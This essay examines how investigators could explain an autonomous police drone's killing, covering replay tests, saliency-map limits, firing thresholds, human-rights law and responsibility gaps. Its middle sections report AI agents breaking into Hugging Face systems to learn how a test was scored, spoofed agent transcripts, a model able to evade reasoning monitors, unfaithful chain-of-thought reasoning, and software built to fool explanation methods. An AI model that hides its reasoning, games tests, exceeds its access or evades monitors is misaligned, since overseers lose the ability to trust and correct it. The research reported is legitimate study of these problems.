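Skin colour is worth including among the edits. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20% in one program and above 34% in the other two. Gun detection is a different task, so the drone might have no such problem or a worse one. After a human shooting, the investigator would have no comparable way to check whether the officer would have fired at the same man with different skin.

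### What replay leaves unexplained

Engineers train this sort of software on thousands of labelled images instead of writing a definition of a firearm into it. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the software's scores mostly match the labels. To score a new image, the software combines these numbers with the image's pixel values through many successive layers of multiplication and addition.

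The investigator could print out every step of the learned model's calculation and repeat it exactly. But the result would still be hard to explain, because no single number in the calculation stands for a barrel or a trigger.

Human Rights Watch claims that it is currently impossible to interrogate and document the steps leading to a deep-learning system's decision. This goes too far, since an investigator can document every multiplication and interrogate the software by rerunning it. The organisation has a stronger point about the people who use such a weapon. They can't turn those steps into a rule for predicting, before anybody dies, which objects the software will mistake for guns.

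Reruns don't easily produce such a rule either. Suppose 20 features of a scene might matter, and each is either present or absent. That gives 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations. Running each one 1,000 times, at 30 reruns a second, would take over a year. The investigator therefore has to choose which combinations to try, and may never think of the one that mattered.

One popular way to explain a model's output is a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly contributed most to the score. A map with a bright patch over the phone would look persuasive in court. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of producing these maps by replacing a model's learned numbers with random ones. This destroys whatever the model has learned, so the heat map should change completely. Some methods' maps did, but others stayed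 nearly the same. Those methods were mostly tracing the outlines of objects in the image, which an investigator could easily mistake for an explanation.

A manufacturer could also design software to defeat some of these methods. Two widely used ones, LIME and SHAP, feed a model many artificial variations of an input and measure how its output changes. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that made discriminatory decisions about real people but switched to harmless criteria when an input looked artificial, so the explanations could hide the role of race. Volkswagen similarly programmed cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A drone's software might also detect the investigator's noisy and edited images and respond differently to them, so she should keep her edits realistic and check that the software she is testing is identical to the copy from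 the drone.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that some popular methods, including SHAP, can be no better than guessing for predicting how a complex model will respond to a change in its input. They also found that running the model repeatedly can work better once someone has specified exactly what they want to know. So the investigator should treat a heat map as a source of ideas to test. If it highlights the phone's camera lens, she can cover the lens in the image and run the software again.

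### Why the threshold was 0.90

Investigators can use replay to see what would have happened with a threshold of 0.95, but they can't learn from it why somebody chose 0.90. A score of 0.91 doesn't mean a 91% chance that the object is a gun, even if the people who approved the weapon thought it did.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of guns but only 1% of phones scored above 0.90 in the manufacturer's tests. If people at roadblocks hold 200 phones for every gun, the drone would on average classify 2 phones as firearms for every 0.95 guns it classified correctly. About two-thirds of the people it fired at would be holding phones.

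With a higher threshold, the drone would fire on fewer people with phones but fail to identify more people with guns. Someone should have weighed these errors against each other. The investigator needs to know what the tests showed, whether the manufacturer gave the police the results, and whether the police told the manufacturer that they planned to use the drone in places where many people would have phones. An engineer may say that he chose 0.90 for an armed raid on a single building and never heard that the police would use the drone at roadblocks.

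The Just Security analysis notes that critics have accused states of too often treating harmful incidents in war as accidents when the cause was systemic. An investigator can check for a systemic cause more easily after an autonomous killing than after a human shooting, because she can run the same software on thousands of other images of people holding phones. If it would have fired at many of them, the police can't plausibly call the killing a freak event.

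### Systems that write out their reasoning

A future weapon might produce an explanation in plain English. Many language models, the technology behind chatbots, write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a drone carried such a model, the investigator could read a paragraph about why the man seemed dangerous. It would resemble an officer's statement, but it would have been written before the shot, when nobody knew that anything had gone wrong.

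A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the reasoning did so only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

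Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a claim that it came from a stolen answer key. When a hint influenced the answer, the worst model mentioned it in its reasoning 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and he used a broader definition of a mention.

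These rates depend on how researchers count. Young scored the same 10,276 answers in two ways and got averages of 69.7% and 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. The rates also varied with the type of hint. The supposedly stolen answer key came up in the reasoning 79.4% of the time, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before came up only 35.5% of the time. An investigator therefore can't apply one published rate to a weapon.

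In a rough keyword count from the same study, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints about 87.5% of the time, but their final answers did so only about 28.6% of the time. An investigator should therefore insist on the full reasoning, because a summary that the system produced for its operators may omit the most important part.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested conditions closer to those of a weapon. They gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as his politics, and checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Some clues were in the user's message, while others came from a software tool, such as a search of his emails. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often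 when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A drone would get nearly all its information in these ways, from sensors and databases. Warning the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem.

A model's stated reasoning sometimes omits the factor that changed its decision, which is what an investigator would most want to know. Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about an applicant's religion to otherwise identical loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. For one pair of applications, it described the same level of debt as an insurmountable problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other, though either explanation would have seemed sensible on its own.

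There is also evidence in favour of written explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped observers, which were other AI models, predict its decisions in similar cases. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. They also helped the observers more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests they contained some information about how the model had decided.

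But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one test, a self-driving car could go straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. The explanation was clear and respectable, but one rerun showed that it was false. An investigator should treat a weapon's written reasoning, like a heat map, as a claim to test.

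This kind of evidence may become scarcer. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and found a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its reasoning compared with earlier models, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI says Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though mostly when tests instructed it to try. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending its design until humans couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. A police force that wanted readable reasoning would have to make it a condition of buying the weapon.

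### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, but the case is a rare example of outsiders using a company's records to find out why its AI system did something harmful. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

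In that time, they used the agents' messages and reasoning to reconstruct a probable motive, which was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. But 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to an outside summary, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. If that figure is right, an investigator can't treat an AI system's transcript as a faithful record, even when the company hands it over willingly. She would have to compare it with records the system couldn't write to, such as network logs.

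Afterwards METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. Investigators should also be able to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of it and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. This last test comes closest to explaining how the software acquired a fault, but it would be expensive, and few arms manufacturers would agree to it without a court order.

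### How well people know their own reasons

An officer can answer questions about why he fired, but a sincere answer may still be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the researchers suggested that position might have affected the choice, almost everybody denied it.

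Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an observer would. Their evidence was that people's explanations tended to match outsiders' guesses. In a test of AI models, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were somewhat more useful than an outsider's. The tasks in the two studies were too different to show that machines explain their behaviour more accurately than people do.

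People can explain choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they usually gave reasons, and some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

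An officer deciding whether to shoot has much more reason to think about what he is doing than someone choosing stockings, but he has very little time, and afterwards he has a strong motive to find a good reason. If he says he fired because the man's hand moved quickly, he may be right. But he may also have fired because his partner shouted, or because the man was black, without being aware that this affected him. The investigator can't rerun the scene without the shout to see whether he would still have fired.

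The officer's account can still be useful. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know what they were paying attention to, feeling and planning, even when they don't know what caused it. An officer who says "I thought it was a gun" is reporting a belief. He may be lying or misremembering, but he doesn't need a theory of his own mind to answer, and his belief matters to the law in its own right. His explanation of why a phone looked like a gun to him is less reliable. On that question, the investigator would probably learn more about the drone from a replay than about the officer from an interview.

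### Whether machines should have to explain more than people

Some researchers think that critics of opaque software are applying a double standard. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues compared human and algorithmic decisions in areas such as hiring. An employer who discriminates can give a false reason, or may not know the true one, and a court cannot examine his thoughts directly. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data and the goal its designers set, and can test what happens when they change an applicant's details. Kleinberg and his colleagues accepted that nobody can tell what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code, but they thought discrimination would still be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person, provided that the law made companies keep the necessary records and open them to inspection.

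In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued more generally that it should usually be enough to explain a machine's decision at the level people normally use with each other. People explain their decisions by talking about their beliefs and aims, and nobody asks a judge to describe what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and his colleagues thought it would be unreasonable to demand that sort of detail from a machine.

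Applied to the roadblock, this would mean accepting that the drone fired because its software classified the phone as a firearm. The officer's equivalent would be that he thought the phone was a gun. His explanation is more informative because other people have eyes and brains like his. They can look at the phone in the same light and judge whether the mistake was understandable, and they have a fair idea of what else he might mistake for a gun. They can't make the same inferences about the drone, because its software may not recognize objects the way people do.

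Human Rights Watch describes a researcher's test of the kind of model an autonomous weapon might use. The model would have applied force to a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. When the researcher gave it more data, it became more confident in the wrong prediction. Few police officers would make that mistake, and an explanation such as "the software predicted a collision" or "the software detected a threat" wouldn't help anybody foresee it.

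Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) that some situations, such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. If an automated car brakes for no visible reason, or fails to brake for a pedestrian, its behavior has to be explained by how its designers built it, because the explanations that people give for their own driving don't fit it.

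The case for a higher standard seems stronger for weapons than for hiring. An officer who tends to mistake black phones for guns endangers the people he meets, but if 300 police drones run software with the same fault, any of them could make the next killing that evening. The investigator therefore needs more than a reason that sounds acceptable for one death, because she has to work out who else the drones would fire at and whether the police should ground them.

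Kleinberg and his colleagues are right that software can make this easier to discover, but the advantage depends on the conditions they set. If the manufacturer won't provide a working copy of the software, she can't run any of her tests, and "firearm, 0.91" will be the only explanation the family gets.

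## Judging lawfulness and assigning responsibility

Even if the investigator proves that the drone fired because its software mistook a phone for a gun, she still has to determine whether the killing was unlawful and who should answer for it. A police officer can make the same mistake without breaking the law. The investigator has to compare what happened with the legal rules on force, then work out which people or organisations failed to follow them.

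### When police may use lethal force

*Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes Beirão and Wouters, 2024) sets out three requirements that lethal force must meet under human rights law. The force must have a basis in national law. It must be strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat, so police must first exhaust any possible and adequate alternatives. It must be proportionate, meaning that police may use no more force than the threat requires. Under the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the use of firearms, officers should normally identify themselves and give a clear warning before they shoot.

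The roadblock drone would probably fail these requirements even if the man had been holding a gun. A man holding a gun may be about to put it down, or he may be an off-duty officer. Whether shooting him was necessary depends on what he was about to do, whom he endangered and what else the police could have tried, and an investigator can't determine any of this from "firearm, 0.91". If the drone's settings show that it fires at anyone whose object scores 0.90 or above, the investigator could conclude without running any replays that the police had approved an unlawful rule.

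A more sophisticated weapon might estimate whether the man was aiming at somebody. The investigator would then have to judge whether that estimate was right and whether the drone had time to warn him. Human Rights Watch doubts that software could ever interpret people's behaviour as well as a human does. It adds that someone facing an armed machine may not know how to behave, and that the machine could mistake their fear for a threat.

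Self-defense, a common justification for police shootings, also doesn't apply here, because a drone can back away or be sacrificed. Unless the man was endangering somebody else, killing him wasn't necessary.

### The shooter's honest belief

After a human shooting, finding a phone on the ground doesn't prove that the officer acted unlawfully, because the honest belief test excuses some mistakes. It comes from a case about three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar on 6 March 1988. Officials had told the soldiers that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a hidden button. In fact they were unarmed, none of them carried a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. (They had left their explosives in another car, in Spain.)

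In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives. It decided that their actions did not in themselves violate the right to life.

The Court returned to this test in a case brought by Patricia Armani Da Silva, a cousin of Jean Charles de Menezes. According to Scottish Legal News' *UK’s failure to prosecute over fatal De Menezes shooting*, she complained that British prosecutors would charge an officer only if they thought a conviction more likely than not. She also objected that an officer claiming self-defence needed only an honest belief that force was necessary, even an unreasonable one.

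In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the applicant by 13 votes to four. The Court explained that it judges subjectively whether an officer had "good reasons" for believing force was necessary. The judges try to put themselves in the officer's position rather than that of a detached observer. An unreasonable belief can still count against the officer, because the less reasonable it is, the harder it is to accept that he really held it.

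Investigators applying this test have to examine the officer's state of mind, including what he saw, what his superiors had told him and what he feared. His own account can decide the case, because prosecutors who can't disprove it will struggle to convict him. American courts rely less on the officer's belief. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), they have asked whether a reasonable officer at the scene could have used the same force, but that still requires a jury to imagine a person in his position.

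No court has decided how the honest belief test would apply to the drone, which had a score and a threshold but no belief, and there are at least two possibilities.

A court might decide that the test doesn't apply, because nobody held an honest but mistaken belief about the man at the roadblock that could excuse the killing. The phone on the ground, together with evidence that he wasn't threatening anyone, would then come close to proving that the state had violated his right to life. On this view, an autonomous killing would be easier to judge than a human shooting.

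Alternatively, a court might apply the test to the people who approved the drone and sent it out. The police would presumably argue that they honestly believed its software was reliable, and that their test results gave them good reasons to believe it. The investigator would then have to examine several people's beliefs instead of one officer's. These people would have formed their beliefs months before the killing, without seeing the man who died. Unlike the officer, they would have had time to write down their reasons.

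### Planning and control

Although the Court excused the soldiers in Gibraltar, the United Kingdom lost the case by ten votes to nine. *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995) reports that the authorities had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence while deploying soldiers trained to use lethal force. The majority also criticised the decision to let the suspects enter Gibraltar, and found that officials had presented their working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties, which made it almost unavoidable that they would shoot.

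A police force does something similar when it sets a drone to fire at a score of 0.90. The engineers know that some objects with high scores are phones, but the drone treats them all as guns. Under *McCann*, the investigator can ask who approved this rule, what allowance they made for errors, and why the drone didn't issue a warning or take a second look. Human rights law therefore already covers the human decisions that lead to an autonomous killing.

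In *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the nine dissenting judges, including Ryssdal and Bernhardt, agreed with the majority about the soldiers but not about the planning, and warned against judging the operation with hindsight. Their warning has some force when officials have to act within hours on poor intelligence, but less when a manufacturer and a police force have months to choose a threshold and can test it on thousands of images.

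The Court has also judged killings in which nobody chose the victims individually. In 2002, Chechen militants took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped in a narcotic gas before storming the building, and around 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the gas. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the Court accepted the decision to use gas, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly. To reach this conclusion, it didn't need to know what anyone believed about a particular hostage, or the exact formula of the gas, which Russia had never disclosed, much as a state might keep a weapon's software secret.

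### What each candidate's case would require

The investigator may want to know whether anyone should go to prison, lose their job or compensate the family. The evidence she needs depends on whom she is investigating.

The operator is the officer who switched the drone on and was supposed to supervise it. A good log would show when she did this, what limits she set, and whether the drone warned her before it fired. If the drone fired 0.4 seconds after detecting the phone, the log would help clear her, because nobody could have reacted in time. But the log wouldn't show what her instructors had taught her about false alarms. The investigator needs training records, the user manual and an interview to establish that.

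The commander decided to use the drones at roadblocks. Under the Basic Principles, senior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officers under their command were using force unlawfully, and they did not do everything in their power to stop it. A drone isn't an officer, so this rule doesn't fit it well. The investigator could instead examine whether the commander's own decision was careless, and logs from earlier missions might help. If the drones had scored dozens of phones at 0.88 or 0.89 in the previous month, somebody reviewing the logs could have predicted that one would soon reach 0.90. The investigator would still have to show that the commander received this information or should have asked for it.

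The programmer may have known about a fault and left it in. Software companies usually keep a history of every change to their code, with a name and a date, so investigators can often find who wrote a particular line. This history is less useful for software that learned from examples, because no programmer chose the internal numbers that made the software mistake a phone for a gun. The investigator would need the test results, the training data and the engineers' messages about both, none of which would be in the drone.

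The manufacturer might be liable for selling a defective product or failing to warn the police about its limits. The investigator could use the software version in the log to find the right test reports, and a replay could demonstrate the fault. But she would also need the contract and the company's correspondence with the police to see what use they had agreed on.

The state is the easiest party to connect to the killing. The police are part of the state, so the family wouldn't have to identify a guilty employee. The family would need to prove that a police drone killed the man and that the use of force was unnecessary or badly planned. The machine record would be most useful here, since it could show which drone fired, at whom and under what rule.

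### The responsibility gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes the best-known argument for a responsibility gap. A crime usually requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent. An autonomous weapon can commit the act but has no state of mind, while the people who built or deployed it may have intended nothing unlawful. Courts can convict someone who deliberately uses such a weapon to murder civilians, but the gap appears when the weapon does something nobody intended or foresaw.

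Human Rights Watch also considered whether a commander could be responsible for the weapon's actions as he would be for a soldier's. This would require a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. Like Heyns, Human Rights Watch doubted that the commander would understand the software well enough, and it added that he might not have time to prevent an unlawful attack. Punishing the weapon afterwards would be pointless.

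Lawsuits wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. Families would need money and technical experts, and the American armed forces and their suppliers have broad legal immunity. When Human Rights Watch renewed the argument in 2025, it explained that a military supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This protection covers suppliers to the federal government, so a company that sold drones to a city's police might not qualify.

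Human Rights Watch thinks it would often be unfair to blame manufacturers anyway. It quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared this to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison isn't very good, because manufacturers have far more control over their software than parents have over their adult children. A manufacturer can run its software through a million test scenes, choose not to sell it, and replace it on every drone by the next morning.

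The organisation's objection to paying families without finding fault is more convincing. Such a scheme could provide money quickly, but it wouldn't punish anyone or give the people responsible much reason to behave differently.

### What people could have foreseen

Much of this argument depends on foreseeability. If nobody could have predicted that the drone would mistake a phone for a gun, it seems unfair to punish anyone for it. This is why Bruun, in her Just Security article, wanted investigators to establish what the users knew or had reason to know. But people can foresee that a system will sometimes make a certain kind of mistake without knowing when it will happen or who will die.

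In the earlier invented example, anyone who knew both the software's error rate and how many people carried phones at roadblocks could have worked out that the drone would fire mostly at people with phones. But the manufacturer might have known only the error rate, and the police only how many people carried phones. Each could truthfully deny foreseeing the result, so investigators would have to prove that the manufacturer and the police should have shared what they knew.

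*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) proposes that states reduce this problem by deciding in advance what each person involved must know, check and approve. The paper, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is about violations of the laws of war, but its proposal could also work for policing. If the rules required a named police official to read the test results and compare them with the planned use, the investigator could ask whether he had done so. She wouldn't have to prove that he had foreseen a death, because failing to check would itself breach his duty.

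Bo and colleagues quote a 2018 British government statement that calls for an "auditable trail of the decision makers", with a record of why they thought a weapon was suitable for a particular use. Such a trail would probably do more to establish responsibility than another camera on the drone. It would also be fairly cheap, though people might sign the forms without reading them.

They also reported that experts disagreed about intent. Some argued that complex software would make it harder to trace a harmful attack to a person's intentions. Others argued that it would be easier because users specify in advance what the weapon should attack and under what conditions. The second view fits the roadblock quite well if a police official chose the rule "fire at 0.90", but less well if he asked for a drone that would stop dangerous people and left the details to the company. Bo and colleagues concluded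 that states should not deploy a weapon if its design would prevent them from tracing unlawful conduct to the people responsible.

A first death also makes later ones easier to foresee. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon that he knew had behaved unpredictably. The police might have an excuse for the first killing over a phone, but the same excuse would be much harder to accept for the second.

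### Comparing the gap with human shootings

Heller's main objection is that Human Rights Watch compared autonomous weapons with an ideal of human accountability. He argues that a gap in accountability is a reason to ban the weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists when humans fire. In his example, a soldier who kills a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade isn't guilty of a war crime, even if he was grossly negligent.

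The attack on the Kunduz hospital supports this. Investigators knew which crew had fired. The American military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, because it concluded that they had not intended to attack a hospital.

Heller also thinks that having many people involved could make it easier to find somebody responsible. He imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it can't tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who activated the weapon may not have known about this fault, but the programmer who tested it may have, and could then be convicted. This works if one person knew enough, but not if the knowledge was divided, as when the manufacturer knows about the phones and the police know about the roadblocks.

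His comparison is also weaker outside war, because ordinary criminal law punishes some honest mistakes. In April 2021 Kim Potter, a police officer in Minnesota, shot and killed Daunte Wright during a traffic stop. She had shouted "Taser" but drawn her pistol by mistake. Nobody seriously claimed that she meant to kill him, but a jury convicted her of manslaughter because she had handled the weapon so carelessly. In principle, prosecutors could bring a similar case against a police chief who carelessly deployed a drone that killed someone. They would find it harder to prove that the chief's carelessness caused the death, because engineers, testers and other officials had also contributed.

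Elaine Herzberg's case shows who may take the blame when several people contribute to a death. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had designed the system to hold back the brakes. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed to watch the road, so the charge itself wasn't unfair. But although the record showed the software's failures in detail, no one who had designed the software was convicted.

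The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has little control over a complicated system but can absorb the blame for it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. A police force could put an officer in charge of 20 drones partly to have somebody to blame.

### How often police are convicted

Even when investigators know which officer fired, a conviction is unusual. The criminologist Philip Stinson keeps a database of criminal cases against American police. By June 2020 he had counted 110 officers charged with murder or manslaughter over on-duty shootings since 2005. Courts had convicted 42 of them, often of a lesser offence, while 50 cases had ended without a conviction and 18 were still open.

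American police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year, according to the Washington Post, which began counting in 2015. If the number was similar in earlier years, there were roughly 15,000 fatal shootings over Stinson's period. On that estimate, prosecutors charged an officer in about 0.7% of them, and courts convicted an officer in about 0.3%.

These figures suggest that knowing who pulled the trigger seldom leads to punishment. They don't mean that investigations failed in the other 99.7% of cases, since many of the people killed were shooting at somebody and American law gives officers a lot of latitude. Still, critics who object to autonomous weapons because no one would go to prison should acknowledge that this is already the normal outcome after a police shooting in the United States.

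A strong recording doesn't guarantee that a jury will convict. In April 2015 Michael Slager, a police officer in South Carolina, shot Walter Scott and reported that Scott had taken his Taser. A passer-by's video showed Scott running away as Slager fired eight times. The state charged Slager with murder within days, but the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. Slager later pleaded guilty to a federal civil rights offence, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

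The video was valuable partly because it contradicted someone's false account. A drone's log might also contradict a police spokesman's account. But the spokesman wouldn't have killed anyone, so catching him in a lie wouldn't identify the person responsible for the death.

### Responsibility without a guilty individual

The only conviction over the Stockwell shooting was of London's Metropolitan Police as an organisation. In November 2007 a jury found the force guilty under health and safety law of failing to protect de Menezes from the risks of its operation, and the judge fined it £175,000. Prosecutors didn't have to prove what Charlie 12 believed when he fired, because the charge concerned how the force had run the operation.

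The same approach would suit an autonomous killing, since the evidence about testing, approval and deployment mostly concerns organisations. In the United States, a family can sue a city if its official policy caused a violation of their relative's constitutional rights. Lawyers often struggle to connect a policy to an officer's split-second decision. The connection would be much more direct if the city had approved a written rule for its drones to fire at 0.90.

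Companies can also be liable without intending any harm. A jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash in Key Largo even though a human driver was also at fault. The verdict is evidence that courts can assign responsibility for what software does, though it doesn't show that families would usually win against a weapons manufacturer.

Human Rights Watch would probably find this insufficient, because it wants individuals to be punished for serious violations. A fine on a police force comes out of public money, and the people who approved the drone could keep their jobs. The family of the man at the roadblock might also want to hear somebody explain in court why he died, as de Menezes's family heard Charlie 12 do.

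Still, the accountability gap appears smaller than Human Rights Watch describes. European law already allows the state to be held responsible, and some officials and companies can be held liable under ordinary negligence law. Punishing individuals would probably be harder than after a human shooting, because responsibility would be divided among more people. But such punishment is already so rare that the practical difference might be small. The difference would be greater in countries that regularly convict officers for unlawful shootings.

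### Correcting the fault in every drone

Punishment is only one part of a remedy. Human Rights Watch notes that international standards also include compensation and guarantees that the violation won't happen again. Engineers who find and correct a software fault can install the new version on the whole fleet, whereas disciplining or retraining a police officer who shoots an unarmed man won't stop his colleagues from making the same mistake. Bo and colleagues note that the US government made a similar argument in the Geneva talks, claiming that autonomous weapons could make it easier to take corrective action after possible violations.

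Cruise did something like this in November 2023, after its taxi dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. It recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars to make them more likely to stay stopped after that kind of collision. A police force could not change the habits of 950 officers that quickly.

But a shared fault can kill repeatedly before anybody corrects it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software that relied on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. American regulators estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime without a correction, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In March 2019 the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people. Only then did regulators around the world ground the planes. (American prosecutors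 charged just one Boeing employee, a pilot accused of misleading regulators, and a jury acquitted him.)

A simple calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose a police force has 300 drones, each of which sees 100 people holding phones every day. Even if the software were good enough to fire at only one phone in a million, the expected number of deaths would be

300 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.03 a day, or about one every 33 days.

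If investigators took 180 days after the first death to find the fault, drones that kept flying would kill about five more people on average in that time. Grounding the fleet on the first day would prevent those deaths, but the police would lose whatever protection the drones provided.

Three hundred officers with the same average error rate would kill as many people, but their mistakes would have various causes, so correcting one cause wouldn't remove the others. The drones might keep mistakenly killing people with the same model of phone or the same skin colour.

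Software that has been corrected to stop mistaking a phone for a gun might start to mistake wallets for guns. Before the police use the new version, engineers should test it on the scenes from past killings and near misses, as well as on new scenes.

Once the investigator has found the fault, she should also search the fleet's records for earlier deaths involving the same software and re-examine the raw images. Some of those cases may have closed years ago because the log recorded a firearm and nobody checked. If the police have kept the images, a family who were told that their son had drawn a gun might learn that he was holding a phone.

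## Whether a human should have to take each lethal decision

After an autonomous killing, engineers, officials and a company may share responsibility, though none of them chose the person who died. States could prevent this by requiring a human to make each decision to kill. The roadblock drone could still watch, classify and warn, but it couldn't shoot until an officer had looked at the man and decided to kill him.

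Supporters of human control argue that investigators need an officer who made the decision to fire. They would know whom to interview, could ask what he saw and why he thought he had to fire, and could recommend prosecution if he had no good answer. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Panama argued that states need human control partly to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the laws of war, according to a United Nations transcript. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots goes further, claiming in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

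"Meaningful human control" can be looser than a human decision on every shot. A commander who lets a weapon attack only tanks, in one valley, for twenty minutes might have meaningful control without choosing any particular tank. Anyone who argues for the stricter requirement has to show that looser control would leave investigators with too little evidence, or with nobody to hold responsible.

Critics can object that human testimony is less reliable than machine records, so requiring a human to take each lethal decision would make killings harder to investigate. In the simulated hostage-taking, 18% of the officers wrongly reported that the man had pointed a gun at them, and several of the Vincennes crew remembered a climbing airliner as much lower than it was. The investigation would also depend on the decision-maker's honesty and willingness to talk.

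### Four cases

Both arguments mix up who makes the lethal decision with how good a record investigators get. The table below separates the two issues. A good record here is one that covers the important moments, survives, and reaches an independent investigator.

| Who decides | Record | What investigators can use | What they are likely to lack | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | Video, radio recordings or computer data, and a shooter they can question about them | A way to test what caused his decision | USS Vincennes |
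| Human | Poor | The shooter's account, other witnesses and physical evidence | A reliable check on his account | Stockwell |
| Machine | Good | The log, the raw images and a decision they can rerun | Anyone who decided to kill this person | The self-driving car in Tempe |
| Machine | Poor | Witnesses, physical evidence, and the people who built and deployed the weapon | Any direct evidence of why it fired | None confirmed |

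People who say that human testimony is less reliable than machine records tend to compare an unrecorded human with a recorded machine, roughly as in the Stockwell shooting and the Tempe crash. Both the decision-maker and the record differ between these cases, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose investigators can establish why the officer fired in 60 of every 100 human shootings with a good record, and in 30 of every 100 without one. For autonomous killings, suppose the figures are 80 and 10. Recorded machines then have a lead of 50 over unrecorded humans, which breaks down as

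80 − 30 = (60 − 30) + (80 − 60) = 30 + 20.

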